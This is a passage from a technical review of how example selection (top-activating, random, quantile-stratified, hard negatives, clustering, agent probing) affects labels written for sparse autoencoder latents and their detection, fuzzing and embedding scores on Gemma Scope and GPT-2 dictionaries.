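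The next table compares the examples the explainer would receive under each scheme, for a latent with 4,000 activating examples. It includes sampling in proportion to activation, which would follow from the argument that passages with stronger activations matter more. The figures for that rule and for equal-width bands assume that activations are exponentially distributed, while the other figures hold for any distribution.

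| Scheme | Share of the prompt from the strongest tenth | Share from the weakest half |
|---|---|---|
| Forty strongest | 100% | 0% |
| Ten bands of equal width | 69% | 10% |
| Twenty from the top 200, twenty from all | 55% | 25% |
| Ten strongest, five from each quartile | 40% | 33% |
| In proportion to activation | 33% | 15% |
| Random, or ten deciles | 10% | 50% |

Delisle and Tan's recipe keeps more of the weak half than EleutherAI's mixture does, but still gives the explainer twelve passages from the strongest tenth. For the food latent, twelve passages plainly about food might well have been enough to reveal the subject, which the explainer could then have recognised in the weaker passages.

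Mixing leaves less room for rare or weak uses than random sampling does. If a use fills the weakest quarter of the distribution, a random sample of forty contains about ten examples of it, while EleutherAI's mixture contains about five. If those five are the harvest latent's examples about kidneys and contact lists, and more than half of the prompt is about field crops, the explainer may treat the five as uninformative, as its instructions allow, and write the same narrow label it would have written from the top examples alone.

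## The case for adding contrasts or separating clusters

Top-activating, quantile-stratified and random sampling all fill the forty places with passages on which the latent fires. Some researchers think such passages are not enough, however they are chosen, because they show what belongs to a concept but not where it stops.

*SAEExplainer* (2026), which presents a language model trained to write labels, gives two examples. One latent fires on the word "Hates" in film titles, but its baseline label described third-person singular verbs. Every passage containing "Hates" fits that label because "Hates" is such a verb, yet texts written from the label did not activate the latent. Neuronpedia had labelled the other latent as web development instructions. Texts written from that label produced no activation because the latent responds to one programming language, Dart.

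A broad label can also fit many distinct latents, a problem McCann (2026) describes in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*. If one latent fires on grain harvests and another on grape harvests, "harvests" is true of both sets of passages, and neither set gives the explainer a reason to be more specific.

### What a missing use can reveal

The objection is a little too strong, because a random sample gives some evidence about the boundary. Suppose forty random activating passages all contain "hates". If other verbs made up half of the latent's activating examples, the chance of drawing none of them would be $0.5^{40}$, or about one in a trillion. An explainer could therefore conclude that the latent responds to "hates" and not to verbs in general.

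Top-activating sampling doesn't support that conclusion, because the forty strongest passages may leave out verbs that activate the latent more weakly.

Even with a random sample, the explainer can infer what a latent doesn't respond to only if it knows the sample is random and considers what is absent from it. This inference is weak for rare uses, which a random sample of forty often misses. One well-chosen passage that doesn't activate the latent can provide this evidence directly.

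### Showing where the latent is silent

In contrastive explaining, the prompt includes some passages on which the latent fires and some on which it does not. The explainer tries to generate a phrase that fits the first group but not the second.

Random silent passages are of little use here. If one passage in a thousand is about farming, there is only a 4% chance that forty random passages include one that is. Passages about trains or tax law would not rule out any plausible label for the harvest latent. The useful passages are hard negatives, which resemble the activating ones but leave the latent at zero. One way to find them is to turn every passage in the corpus into a vector that represents its meaning, look up the nearest neighbours of the activating passages, and discard those on which the latent fires.

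The next table shows how three possible labels for the harvest latent would classify three passages. The barley passage is a hard negative.

| Passage | Latent | "farming field crops" | "harvests of field crops" | "harvesting in any sense" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| combines began the wheat harvest in late July | fires | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| farmers sowed winter barley in October | silent | accepts | rejects | rejects |
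| surgeons harvest the kidney within hours | fires | rejects | rejects | accepts |

The barley passage rules out "farming field crops" but doesn't help choose between the other two labels. That choice depends on the kidney passage, a weak activating example. Hard negatives correct labels that are too broad, while fixing labels that are too narrow requires activating examples from a range of strengths. An explainer that sees hard negatives and only the strongest activating passages may write an even narrower label than it would without the negatives.

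Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, use hard negatives to challenge labels that an explainer has already written. They select sentences by similarity and report that these "close negative sentences" are more effective at proving labels wrong. They also change how the explainer works, in two ways:

- A label has separate components, so that a latent with several meanings does not have to fit into one phrase. For the harvest latent, the components might be crops, organs and personal data. Paulo and colleagues' prompt, by contrast, tells the explainer not to list alternatives.
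- The explainer revises its labels repeatedly, in a tree. One label can lead to several different revisions, so a bad rewrite need not end the search.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi report that both changes improve label quality and that testing with similar sentences exposes biases in existing methods. They changed the format and the search as well as the negatives, so the improvement can't be credited to contrast alone.

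*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to latents that seem to respond to reasoning, inserting tokens into texts and using a language model to help construct counterexamples.

Other researchers, including Paulo and colleagues, use passages that don't activate the latent only when they score a label. Delisle and Tan make the scoring harder by choosing passages that instead activate a latent with a similar decoder direction. These passages would also suit the explainer's prompt, because they distinguish a latent from neighbours that might otherwise get the same label.

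Contrastive prompts require a modest amount of extra computation. A corpus of 10 million tokens contains about 312,000 passages of 32 tokens, and a team has to convert them to vectors only once for all latents. Adding ten hard negatives to forty activating passages makes the passage text 25% longer. Repeated revision requires more computation, since each new label needs at least one more call to a language model.

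A harder problem is that some silent passages, such as the hay barn passage for the harvest latent, fall just below the latent's threshold. The barn passage closely resembles the activating passages, so a similarity search would probably pick it, and the explainer might then exclude barns only because of where the threshold lies.

### A label for each cluster

If a latent has several meanings, an explainer that must write one phrase will either choose between them or find something vague that covers them all. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, sort the passages into groups first and label each group separately. PRISM works in three steps:

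1. It ranks excerpts of 512 tokens by their mean activation and draws 1,000 of them at regular steps between the 99th and 100th percentiles.
2. A sentence encoder turns each excerpt into a vector, and the k-means algorithm, which groups nearby vectors, divides them into five clusters.
3. Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 excerpts with the highest mean activation in each cluster, with the most active tokens in square brackets, and writes one label per cluster.

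One example in the PRISM paper is a neuron in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic. PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. A single phrase broad enough to cover all of these would probably apply to nearly any English text.

PRISM still favors strong activations. If a latent fires in 20% of excerpts, the top 1% of all excerpts contains only the strongest 5% of those that activate it. If a latent fires in fewer than 1% of excerpts, the top 1% includes all of its activating excerpts, but the explainer still receives only the 20 strongest from each cluster. The harvest latent's excerpts about kidneys and contact lists might form their own clusters and get labels, but only if they are in the sample.

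PRISM also measures strength unusually, by averaging activations over the whole excerpt. Consider two 512-token excerpts. One has a single activation of 9.6, for a mean of about 0.02, and the other has ten activations of 2.9, for a mean of about 0.06. PRISM would rank the second excerpt higher, but top-activating sampling by the strongest token would put the first far ahead.

The clusters reflect the meaning of the excerpts, which isn't always what activates the latent. A latent that fires on "is" in many kinds of text could end up with five labels about five topics, none of which mentions the verb. K-means also always produces five clusters, so even a latent with one meaning gets five labels. Kopf and colleagues therefore measure how similar the five labels are. A high average similarity suggests that the latent has one meaning, and a low one suggests that it has several.

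To test each label, a language model writes text that fits it, and the neuron's activations on that text are compared with those on ordinary text. The comparison uses AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen text written for the label activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen ordinary text, so 0.5 is chance level. One check on GPT-2 XL neurons used labels written for random clusters, and another used labels borrowed from other neurons.

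| Labels tested | Best of the five labels | Average of the five labels |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Written for random clusters | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Borrowed from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The best of the five labels scores well, but partly by luck, since even labels borrowed from other neurons reach 0.65 when only the best of five counts. The average score better reflects what a reader of all five labels would find. It is much lower, though still clearly above both controls.

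Five labels also create a problem for detection. If the scorer accepts a passage whenever any label fits, adding labels can only raise recall and lower specificity. If each of the five labels led the scorer to wrongly accept 5% of non-activating passages, and the errors were independent, the scorer would wrongly accept about 23% of them overall.

Kopf and colleagues compared PRISM with two existing methods and report that PRISM's descriptions were more accurate. Their experiments include residual-stream latents from Gemma Scope, in an early, a middle and a late layer. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct they used MLP neurons, so the results don't cover Llama Scope. PRISM also requires processing 51,200 tokens per latent (five clusters of 20 excerpts, each 512 tokens long), forty times the passage text in Paulo and colleagues' prompt. Kopf and colleagues found that smaller language models wrote generic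 or poor labels.

### Testing labels on newly written text

An agent is a language model that chooses its next step and runs tools. It can write a label, work out which text could prove the label wrong, and check whether the latent fires on that text, so it doesn't need a fixed set of examples.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides this work among four GPT-5 agents: an explainer, a designer, an analyser and a reviewer. The agents still start from ten top-activating passages on Neuronpedia and write four candidate labels.

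Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent called DAFI that also describes what a latent does to the model's output. For the input side, a language model reads the current label and writes two sets of prompts, some that should activate the latent and some on neighbouring subjects that shouldn't. If $A$ is the share of the first set on which the latent fires and $B$ the share of the second on which it stays silent, the Input score is

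$$S = \frac{2AB}{A + B}$$

This harmonic mean falls below the ordinary average when the two shares differ. A label with $A = 0.9$ and $B = 0.5$ scores 0.64 instead of 0.70. To pass, a label needs at least 0.8 on both shares. DAFI revises failing labels for up to ten rounds and keeps the best version.

The suggested repairs mostly make labels narrower. When prompts that fit the label fail to activate the latent, DAFI limits the label to the tokens that did activate it. When the latent fires on neighbouring subjects, the suggested repair is to add explicit exclusions and write harder prompts. But such activations can also mean that the label is too narrow. If the label is "harvests of field crops" and the latent also fires on the harvesting of a kidney, an exclusion for surgery would make the label worse.

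Liu and colleagues tested DAFI on Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 latents each, from five layers of Gemma 2 2B. They gave the same task to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent.

| Method | Latents | Input score | Tokens used per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 78.3% | 0.80 million |
| DAFI | 100 | 91.4% | 0.76 million |
| Claude Code, limited budget | 25 | 84.0% | 3.1 million |
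| Claude Code, no limit | 25 | 94.0% | 13.3 million |

DAFI has a large lead over SAGE, but it revises its labels using the same kind of score shown in the table. A test on passages from an existing corpus would be more independent.

The score also depends on a threshold that DAFI computes separately for each label, treating any activation below it as inactive. If the threshold is well above zero, weak activations outside the label won't lower the score.

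The initial examples seem to matter less when the explainer can test its label and correct it. DAFI can start with activating examples from Neuronpedia, or it can do without a corpus and probe single tokens. The simplest form of probing runs every token in the vocabulary through the model, each on its own after a start-of-text marker, and records which ones activate the latent. Labels based on Neuronpedia's examples scored 82.1% before revision and 91.4% after, while those based on probing went from 72.7% to 88.5%. Revision therefore reduced the gap from 9.4 points to 2.9.

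Probing can find tokens that are missing from Neuronpedia's examples. But testing a token in isolation can't show how context affects the latent, so a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" would look inactive. DAFI can change the surrounding text in later rounds, but the agent must first hypothesize that context matters.

Probing one latent takes about 0.59 million tokens of model input, compared with 4.72 million for a pass through the corpus. If each latent needed its own full scan, probing eight latents would take about as many tokens as the corpus pass, which covers every latent in the dictionary. Latents could share the first scan of the vocabulary, which would make probing competitive for larger sets of latents.

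The number of tokens the agent itself reads and writes is a bigger obstacle. At 0.76 million tokens per latent, a dictionary of 16,000 latents would take about 12 billion tokens, including the work on outputs. EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 latents the ordinary way would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1, or less than a tenth of a cent each. Agents make much more sense for a few latents of particular interest than for a whole dictionary.

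Liu and colleagues also ran DAFI on Qwen-Scope, a set of dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen models, where its Input score was 75.3%, or 80.5% with techniques it had learned on Gemma Scope. They did not test Llama Scope. Their work on outputs also shows a limit of any label based only on where a latent fires. Among 215 latents with reliable descriptions of both the activating text and the output effect, the two differed in meaning for 71%. One latent fires on text about tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu, an effect that no selection of activating or silent passages would show.

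### Labels without any examples

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains a latent using its decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction, instead of passages. The method inserts this direction into a language model while the model processes a fixed request for an explanation. The model, already trained on thousands of pairs of directions and labels, then writes a label for the new direction. Since only the direction changes from one latent to the next, there is no corpus to scan and no sampling rule to choose.

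They tested this on Gemma Scope 2, with Gemma 3 models of three sizes, and had a language model judge whether each new label agreed with Neuronpedia's. Agreement varied widely with model size and layer. With 12,000 training pairs, the labels for the 27-billion-parameter model agreed on 48% of the main test latents at layer 16 and 25% at layer 53. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the figures were 20% at layer 7 and 4% at layer 22. Using 48,000 pairs raised the 48% figure to 52%.

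When the new label disagrees with Neuronpedia's, either one may be wrong. Meng and colleagues make the same point, and they don't treat agreement as proof that a label is correct. Their test latents are also easier than average, since they kept only latents that had a clear pattern across their top passages and a specific, well-supported label. This filter was less likely to keep latents with several uses or vague labels, for which a new method would be most valuable.

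Some of the agreement may come from similar latents having similar labels. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) compares a trained explainer of the same general kind with a simple baseline that finds the training latent whose direction best matches the new one and copies its label. A trained explainer has to beat this baseline to show that it can do more than reuse the label of a similar latent.

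Once trained, the verbalizer needs only one short prompt per latent. But its training pairs for one dictionary covered 48,000 of the 262,000 latents (18%), and those 48,000 first had to be labeled from passages. To reduce that work for other models, Meng and colleagues use ordinary unlabeled text to train an adapter, a linear map that translates directions from one model's vector space into another's.

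The training labels came from each latent's top-activating passages, so a verbalizer learns to predict the label that such passages would produce. If the top passages for a harvest latent led to the label "field crops", the verbalizer would learn to give that label for the latent's direction. The method would work just as well with labels written from random samples or with hard negatives, but someone would still have to choose which examples to show the first explainer.

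## How each choice changes the label and its scores

Paulo and colleagues made the only direct comparison of the three rules on Gemma Scope. Spreading the examples raised the median detection and fuzzing scores by only 0.02 to 0.04 over showing just the strongest ones, but some individual labels changed completely, and not always for the better.

### The comparison on Gemma Scope

The test used a little over 500 latents from the 131,072-latent dictionary for the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, quantized to 4 bits, wrote the labels. The same model scored each label on the usual 200 test passages, half of them activating passages spread evenly over the deciles. The table gives the median score, with the interquartile range in brackets.

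| Score | Random examples | Quantile-stratified examples | Top-activating examples | Baseline: a label picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.76 (0.68–0.86) | 0.77 (0.69–0.87) | 0.73 (0.64–0.83) | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) |
| Detection | 0.74 (0.62–0.84) | 0.74 (0.64–0.85) | 0.72 (0.62–0.82) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |
| Embedding | 0.66 (0.56–0.78) | 0.68 (0.57–0.80) | 0.70 (0.58–0.80) | 0.51 (0.44–0.57) |

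Labels from the top examples score far better than the baseline, and labels from random or quantile samples score slightly better still. On fuzzing, labels from top examples beat the baseline by 0.22, those from random samples by 0.25, and those from quantile samples by 0.26. On detection, the margins are 0.21 for top examples and 0.23 for both of the others.

Paulo and colleagues call the improvement over top examples significant. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the bracketed ranges give a standard error of about 0.012 for the difference between two medians of 500 latents. The fuzzing gaps of 0.03 and 0.04 are more than two standard errors, but the detection gap of 0.02 is less than two. This estimate treats the sets of scores as independent, although they come from the same pool of latents. Comparing the scores latent by latent would be more sensitive and might well confirm the detection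 gap too.

Random and quantile sampling differ by 0.01 on fuzzing scores, which is within the noise. This is expected, because both rules select nearly the same mix of activation strengths.

It's less clear how extreme the top examples were. Paulo and colleagues mostly say "top activating examples", but in one caption they refer to labels generated from the top quantiles. They may have drawn passages from the strongest band instead of taking the forty strongest, which would be a less extreme version of top-activating sampling.

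### What the averages hide about weak activations

Paulo and colleagues also plot accuracy separately for each decile and for the non-activating passages. With labels from top examples, the scorer was better at rejecting non-activating text but worse at recognising activating passages outside the strongest deciles, and worst in the weakest ones. With labels from spread samples, accuracy also fell towards the weak end, but less steeply.

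These two effects partly cancel in the overall score. Accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so a fall of 0.03 means that the loss of recall exceeds the gain in specificity by 0.06. The individual changes can be much larger than either figure. Here are two invented labels for one latent:

| | Label from random examples | Label from top examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in the strongest decile | 90% | 92% |
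| Accepted in the weakest decile | 63% | 38% |
| Recall, if acceptance falls evenly between them | 76.5% | 65% |
| Specificity | 78% | 84% |
| Accuracy | 77% | 74.5% |

The accuracies differ by less than three points, but in the weakest decile the second label misses 25 more passages in every hundred. Someone checking whether the latent is active at all would notice this, but someone looking only at strong activations would not.

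A person searching ordinary text for passages that activate the latent might still prefer the second label. If one passage in a thousand activates the latent, the second label would produce about 6,000 fewer false hits per 100,000 passages and miss about a dozen more true ones.

### Embedding scores reverse the order

In embedding scoring, a small model turns the label and the test passages into vectors. The score is the chance that a random activating passage lies closer to the label than a random non-activating one. Labels written from top examples scored highest, at 0.70, followed by those from quantile samples at 0.68 and random samples at 0.66.

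Part of the reason may be that embedding scoring only ranks passages by their similarity to the label, while a detection scorer gives a yes-or-no answer for each one. Given the label "harvests of field crops", a detection scorer will probably reject a passage about harvesting a kidney. An embedding model may still rank that passage above one about tax law, which counts in the label's favor. A narrow label therefore loses less of its score under embedding scoring.

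Embedding models also respond mainly to the subject of a text. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in layer 24 that fires on "plus", in sentences about construction costs or a baker's potato bread. Its label, which describes logical operators and conjunctions, scored 0.73 on simulation, where the model could pick out the word. It scored 0.43 on embedding, because sentences about bread and building work don't resemble a description of conjunctions. If random samples more often lead the explainer to describe grammar, and top samples lead it to name a subject, labels written from top samples will get higher embedding scores.

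A related method, which compares passages with one another and uses no label, has the same weakness. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports that the method is not very sensitive to which token the latent fires on. Its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the results of people asked to spot the passage that didn't belong, and 0.84 with the results of a language model given the same task.

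There is good reason to give the embedding scores less weight. Across the 81 labels that people rated, embedding scores had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the human ratings, about half that of fuzzing or detection.

In Paulo and colleagues' comparison of explainers, labels that a person wrote for 100 latents had the highest median embedding score, 0.71, but did no better than Llama's on fuzzing and detection. People may do something when they write labels, such as naming the subject plainly, that raises the embedding score but not the other two.

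### Two latents that moved in opposite directions

A wider range of examples can broaden a label, as it did for latent 209 in layer 8. Given the top examples, the explainer described a buffer as "something that separates, shields, or protects one thing from another", in settings from chemistry to data processing. When the examples came from the whole range, it described buffers, zones and cushions, and added the "colloquialisms" "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" (the television heroine).

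| Latent | Examples shown | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer (layer 8, latent 209) | Top | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Buffer (layer 8, latent 209) | Whole range | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food (layer 32, latent 293) | Top | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food (layer 32, latent 293) | Random | 0.57 | 0.54 |

With a detection score of 0.74, the scorer may have missed many activating passages. If it correctly rejected all 100 non-activating passages, it accepted only 48 of the 100 activating ones. That is probably close to what happened, since random passages seldom mention buffers. By the same calculation, it accepted at least 86 activating passages with the second label.

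The latent probably responds to the letters "buff", regardless of the word's meaning, but neither label describes it that way. The whole-range label covers the different words by listing alternatives, which the prompt had told the explainer not to do. It also includes zones and cushions, which may not activate the latent. If they don't, including them would barely lower the score, because few random passages mention cushions. The score of 0.93 shows that the label works well on this test, but "words containing 'buff'" might be shorter and more accurate.

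The food latent, number 293 in layer 32, showed the opposite pattern. Its top examples produced the label "Descriptions of food or events where food is involved", while random examples produced a label about tokens near "prepositions, articles" and similar words. Nearly every English sentence contains a preposition or an article, so the second label gave the scorer almost no information for telling activating text from other text.

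Paulo and colleagues treat this label as too broad. The explainer dropped the subject altogether, which is a different kind of failure from replacing "food" with, say, "household goods". It may also have been bad luck, since another random draw of examples could have contained more obvious meals. With one draw per latent, there is no way to tell.

Both changes are far larger than the uncertainty in a single score. An accuracy of about 0.75 on 200 passages has a standard error of roughly 0.03, and these labels' scores changed by between 0.15 and 0.35. But Paulo and colleagues selected the two latents as illustrations, so they don't show how common either failure is.

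Scores for individual latents may change a lot even when the medians differ only slightly. Suppose a spread sample raised the scores of a fifth of all latents by 0.20, lowered those of a twentieth by 0.30 and left the rest unchanged. The average would rise by only 0.025, close to the gaps in the table, although a quarter of the labels had become much better or much worse.

One way to use this is to write a label under each rule and keep the one that scores higher on passages reserved for that choice. Most of the added cost would come from scoring. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million latents with their set-up costs $200. They estimate that detection scoring with Llama 3.1 70B costs $588 per 100,000 latents, so testing one label for each of a million latents would cost about $5,900.

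### The sampling rule beside other choices

Fuzzing scores differ much more between latents than between rules for choosing examples. Half of all fuzzing scores fall within a band about 0.18 wide, which is five or six times the gap between top and random samples. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen latent labelled from spread examples would have a higher fuzzing score than an unrelated latent labelled from top examples only about 57% of the time.

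Paulo and colleagues varied several other parts of the pipeline and measured the effects with the same scores. The next table gives the change in the median score for each.

| Change | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top to random examples | +0.03 | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| Top to quantile-stratified examples | +0.04 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| 10 to 40 examples | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B as explainer | +0.06 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
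| Llama 3.1 70B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet as explainer | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B as scorer | +0.06 | +0.04 | not reported |
| Asking the explainer to reason step by step | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 16,384 to 131,072 latents in the dictionary | +0.03 | +0.04 | not reported |

Choosing examples from across the activation range instead of only the top ones improves scores about as much as showing forty passages instead of ten. It adds no work at the labelling stage once the activations are saved, whereas thirty more passages make every prompt longer. Using a better explainer model helps more, up to a point. Moving from the 8-billion-parameter Llama to the 70-billion one improved scores a good deal, but moving from there to Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly helped, although Paulo and colleagues had tuned their prompts for Llama and not for Claude.

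Puri and colleagues found a similar pattern on Gemma Scope using four measures of their own. Scores on three of the four rose steadily but only slightly as they increased the number of worked examples in the prompt from zero to twenty. Stronger explainers wrote better descriptions, and the smallest one they tried, Llama 3.2 1B, often failed to follow the required format.

The larger Gemma Scope dictionary outscores the smaller one (last row of the table) by about as much as spread examples outscore top ones. Comparing dictionaries can therefore mislead when their labels come from different kinds of examples. If one team labelled the larger dictionary from top examples and another labelled the smaller one from random examples, most of the difference in scores could disappear, and readers might conclude that the extra latents brought no benefit.

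van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this kind of confusion directly. They used dictionaries for two other models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed the corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the labels. Together these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of dictionary did. They did not compare the three sampling rules.

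They used the intraclass correlation to measure how consistent each latent's score was across conditions. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. A value near 1 means the latents' relative scores stay similar when a condition changes, and a value near 0 means they don't.

| Condition changed | Fuzzing, Pythia | Fuzzing, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
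|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Explainer | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the label | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Fuzzing scores were unstable even when only the wording of a label changed. Top examples tend to produce shorter labels, so some of the gap in fuzzing scores between the sampling rules could come from style instead of content. Detection scores were much steadier under rewording, and they show a smaller gap between the rules. Neither score was reliable for individual latents when the draw of examples changed.

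Average scores were more stable. The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four quite different corpora, including Wikipedia and computer code. This supports treating the differences between sampling rules in Paulo and colleagues' medians as real but small, and a change of a few points in any one latent's score as noise. However, the 0.033 spread between corpora is as large as most of the gaps between sampling rules.

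Fuzzing test items can also give away the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia for 500 latents of GPT-2 Small, in which passages with false marks all had a fixed number of marked tokens. A rule based only on the number of marks had an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the label. Simple rules of this kind also beat the stored scorers on twelve latents from a Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Chen found a related clue in the current version of Delphi, which always puts the false marks in the same position.

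The scorer probably didn't rely much on such clues in Paulo and colleagues' comparison. Labels picked at random had a median fuzzing score of 0.51, and a scorer that followed the marks would have done well with those labels too. Relying on the clues would have led it to give every label similar scores, hiding some of the difference between the rules. Chen also found little sign that language models used the position of the marks as a clue, though only 16 items per scorer could show it.

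### The earlier comparison on GPT-2

EleutherAI had reached the same conclusion about top examples in July 2024, using GPT-2 dictionaries with about 132,000 latents. Llama 3 70B wrote and scored the labels. The experiment covered nine ways of choosing examples, including the top ten, twenty or forty passages, as well as the random samples, the draws from the top 200 and the mixture already described.

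Labels written from only the most strongly activating passages scored lower on detection than labels written from the whole activation range, and fuzzing scores showed a similar trend. EleutherAI described the labels from the strongest passages as narrow. It also tested the labels for three early-layer latents on 1,000 examples sorted into twenty levels of activation. Labels from the whole range stayed more accurate at the weaker levels, as they later did on Gemma Scope.

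The fuzzing half of this result is weak because EleutherAI reported that the scorer "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples", which are passages with the wrong tokens marked. For labels from random samples, fuzzing and detection scores were uncorrelated. In the later Gemma Scope work, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 across 800 labels.

The detection result is more useful because it shows the same ordering in a different language model with a different type of dictionary. But it isn't an independent replication, because many of the same people ran both experiments. Both also used a Llama model of similar size as explainer and scorer, and both tested labels on activating passages spread evenly over the deciles. Whether this test gives spread samples an advantage is a separate question.

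### Newer explainers and Llama Scope

No published study appears to have repeated the three-way comparison with an explainer from 2025 or 2026, or on Llama Scope. Recent studies have mostly adopted a sampling rule without testing it against the others. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) presents EleutherAI's ten deciles as the way to make labels cover weak and strong activations. Delisle and Tan used their mixture of top and quartile examples for every latent. They did improve one part of the earlier design by having Qwen2.5 32B and Mistral Small 24B score each other's labels rather than their own.

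*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing labels made from different kinds of input. It describes a system that helps researchers find out why a label fails, which they tried on all 16,384 latents of a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each latent had three labels. Llama 3.1 70B wrote one from twenty passages, five from each quarter of the activation range. The other two, by GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, came from Neuronpedia and used different inputs. Because the explainer and the examples changed together, a difference in scores between these labels can't be attributed to sampling.

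One of their findings suggests a limit on what any sampling rule can achieve. Three researchers used the system to sort the latents, and put between 43% and 46% in a group whose activating passages have no coherent pattern. No choice of passages would give such a latent a good label. But each researcher judged only 16 to 25 of the latents by hand, and a classifier assigned the rest. When Kim and colleagues checked the classifier's assignments against a reference set, the two agreed poorly, so the percentages are very uncertain.

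Spread samples would probably compare better with newer explainers. A stronger model should be better at noticing the meals in a noisy set of passages, which would prevent failures like the food label. But it still couldn't have inferred from passages about chemical and digital buffers that the latent also fires on "Buffy", because a better explainer can't make up for information missing from the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly tied, so the improvement may be small, at least with prompts written for Llama.

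Paulo and colleagues' own dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B are not a substitute for Llama Scope. The paper gives the number of latents as 65,000 in one place and 262,000 in another, and neither matches a Llama Scope width. Labels for the residual-stream dictionary had high median scores, 0.81 on fuzzing and 0.83 on detection, but the comparison of sampling rules used only the Gemma dictionary, so these scores don't show how the rules would rank on any Llama dictionary.

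The tools for a test on Llama Scope already exist. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) used Delphi's detection scoring on Llama Scope labels, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the scorer and passages from Neuronpedia. *SAEExplainer* compares an explainer at successive stages of training, using latents from layer 15 of Llama Scope. Its labels were too broad early in training and became more precise once the training rewarded them by how strongly the text they led to activated the latent. In either set-up, a researcher could keep the explainer fixed and change only the passages.

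The gap could well differ in size there, because the two suites set their activation thresholds differently and so may cut off weak activations at different points. On Gemma Scope, labels from top examples lost most of their accuracy in the weak deciles.

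## Whether the test passages decide which rule wins

Paulo and colleagues drew their activating test passages equally from all ten deciles, so the weak deciles had a large effect on that comparison. Random and quantile-stratified sampling give the explainer the same mix, while top-activating sampling gives it only the strongest examples. Anyone who prefers top examples can therefore object that the test favoured the other two rules.

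EleutherAI has conceded that scores should rise when the explainer's examples and the test passages come from the same part of the distribution. Paulo and colleagues say that testing only on the strongest passages would hide what labels based on top examples miss, and they treat this as a fault in such tests.

Older tests, by contrast, favored labels written from top examples. Researchers who used simulation usually tested labels on a mix of the strongest passages and random ones. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so they could test only a few passages per latent, and including strong ones made the scores less noisy. But latents rarely activate on random text, so almost every activating passage in such a test was a top example.

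### What a matched test measures

Labels with almost nothing in common can get similar scores for the same latent when each is tested on the corpus it was written from. Van der Ben and colleagues labelled the same latents separately on four corpora and scored each label on its own corpus. For one latent of the Apertus-8B model, the explainer's labels described headings and titles on the Pile, physical properties of objects on C4 (cleaned web text), attributed statements on Wikipedia and assembly language on GitHub code. Their detection scores were 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.65. None of these scores is good, but anyone who saw only the scores would think the labels were equally accurate, even though the assembly-language label would presumably have failed on Wikipedia.

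A test isn't circular just because the two samples match, though. If the test passages are separate from the explainer's examples, the explainer still has to find a pattern that carries over to new text. It can fail even when the samples match, as it did with random examples for the food latent.

Testing equally on all ten deciles also makes sense. Each decile contains a tenth of the latent's activating examples, so the test has the same mix of activation strengths as a random sample of activating passages. It measures how well the label predicts whether the latent is active at all. A reader who plans to amplify the latent, and cares only about strong activations, needs a different test.

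Both tests fit one formula. Let $w_d$ be the share of activating test passages that come from decile $d$, $r_d$ the label's recall in that decile, and $s$ its specificity. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_{d=1}^{10} w_d\, r_d + s\right)$$

Paulo and colleagues' test gives each decile's recall a weight $w_d$ of 0.1, while a test on only the strongest decile gives that decile a weight of 1 and the rest 0. If a team publishes the ten recall values and the specificity, readers can apply whatever weights suit their purpose. The specificity can also change a great deal with the choice of non-activating passages.

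The three studies with the most detail on their tests made quite different choices:

| Study | Examples the explainer read | Activating test passages | Non-activating test passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Random, quantile-stratified or top | 10 from each decile | 100 |
| Delisle and Tan | Up to 10 top and 5 from each quartile | Up to 50 across the quartiles | 50 random, or up to 50 hard negatives |
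| van der Ben and colleagues | 10 strong passages | The 10 strongest | 10 random |

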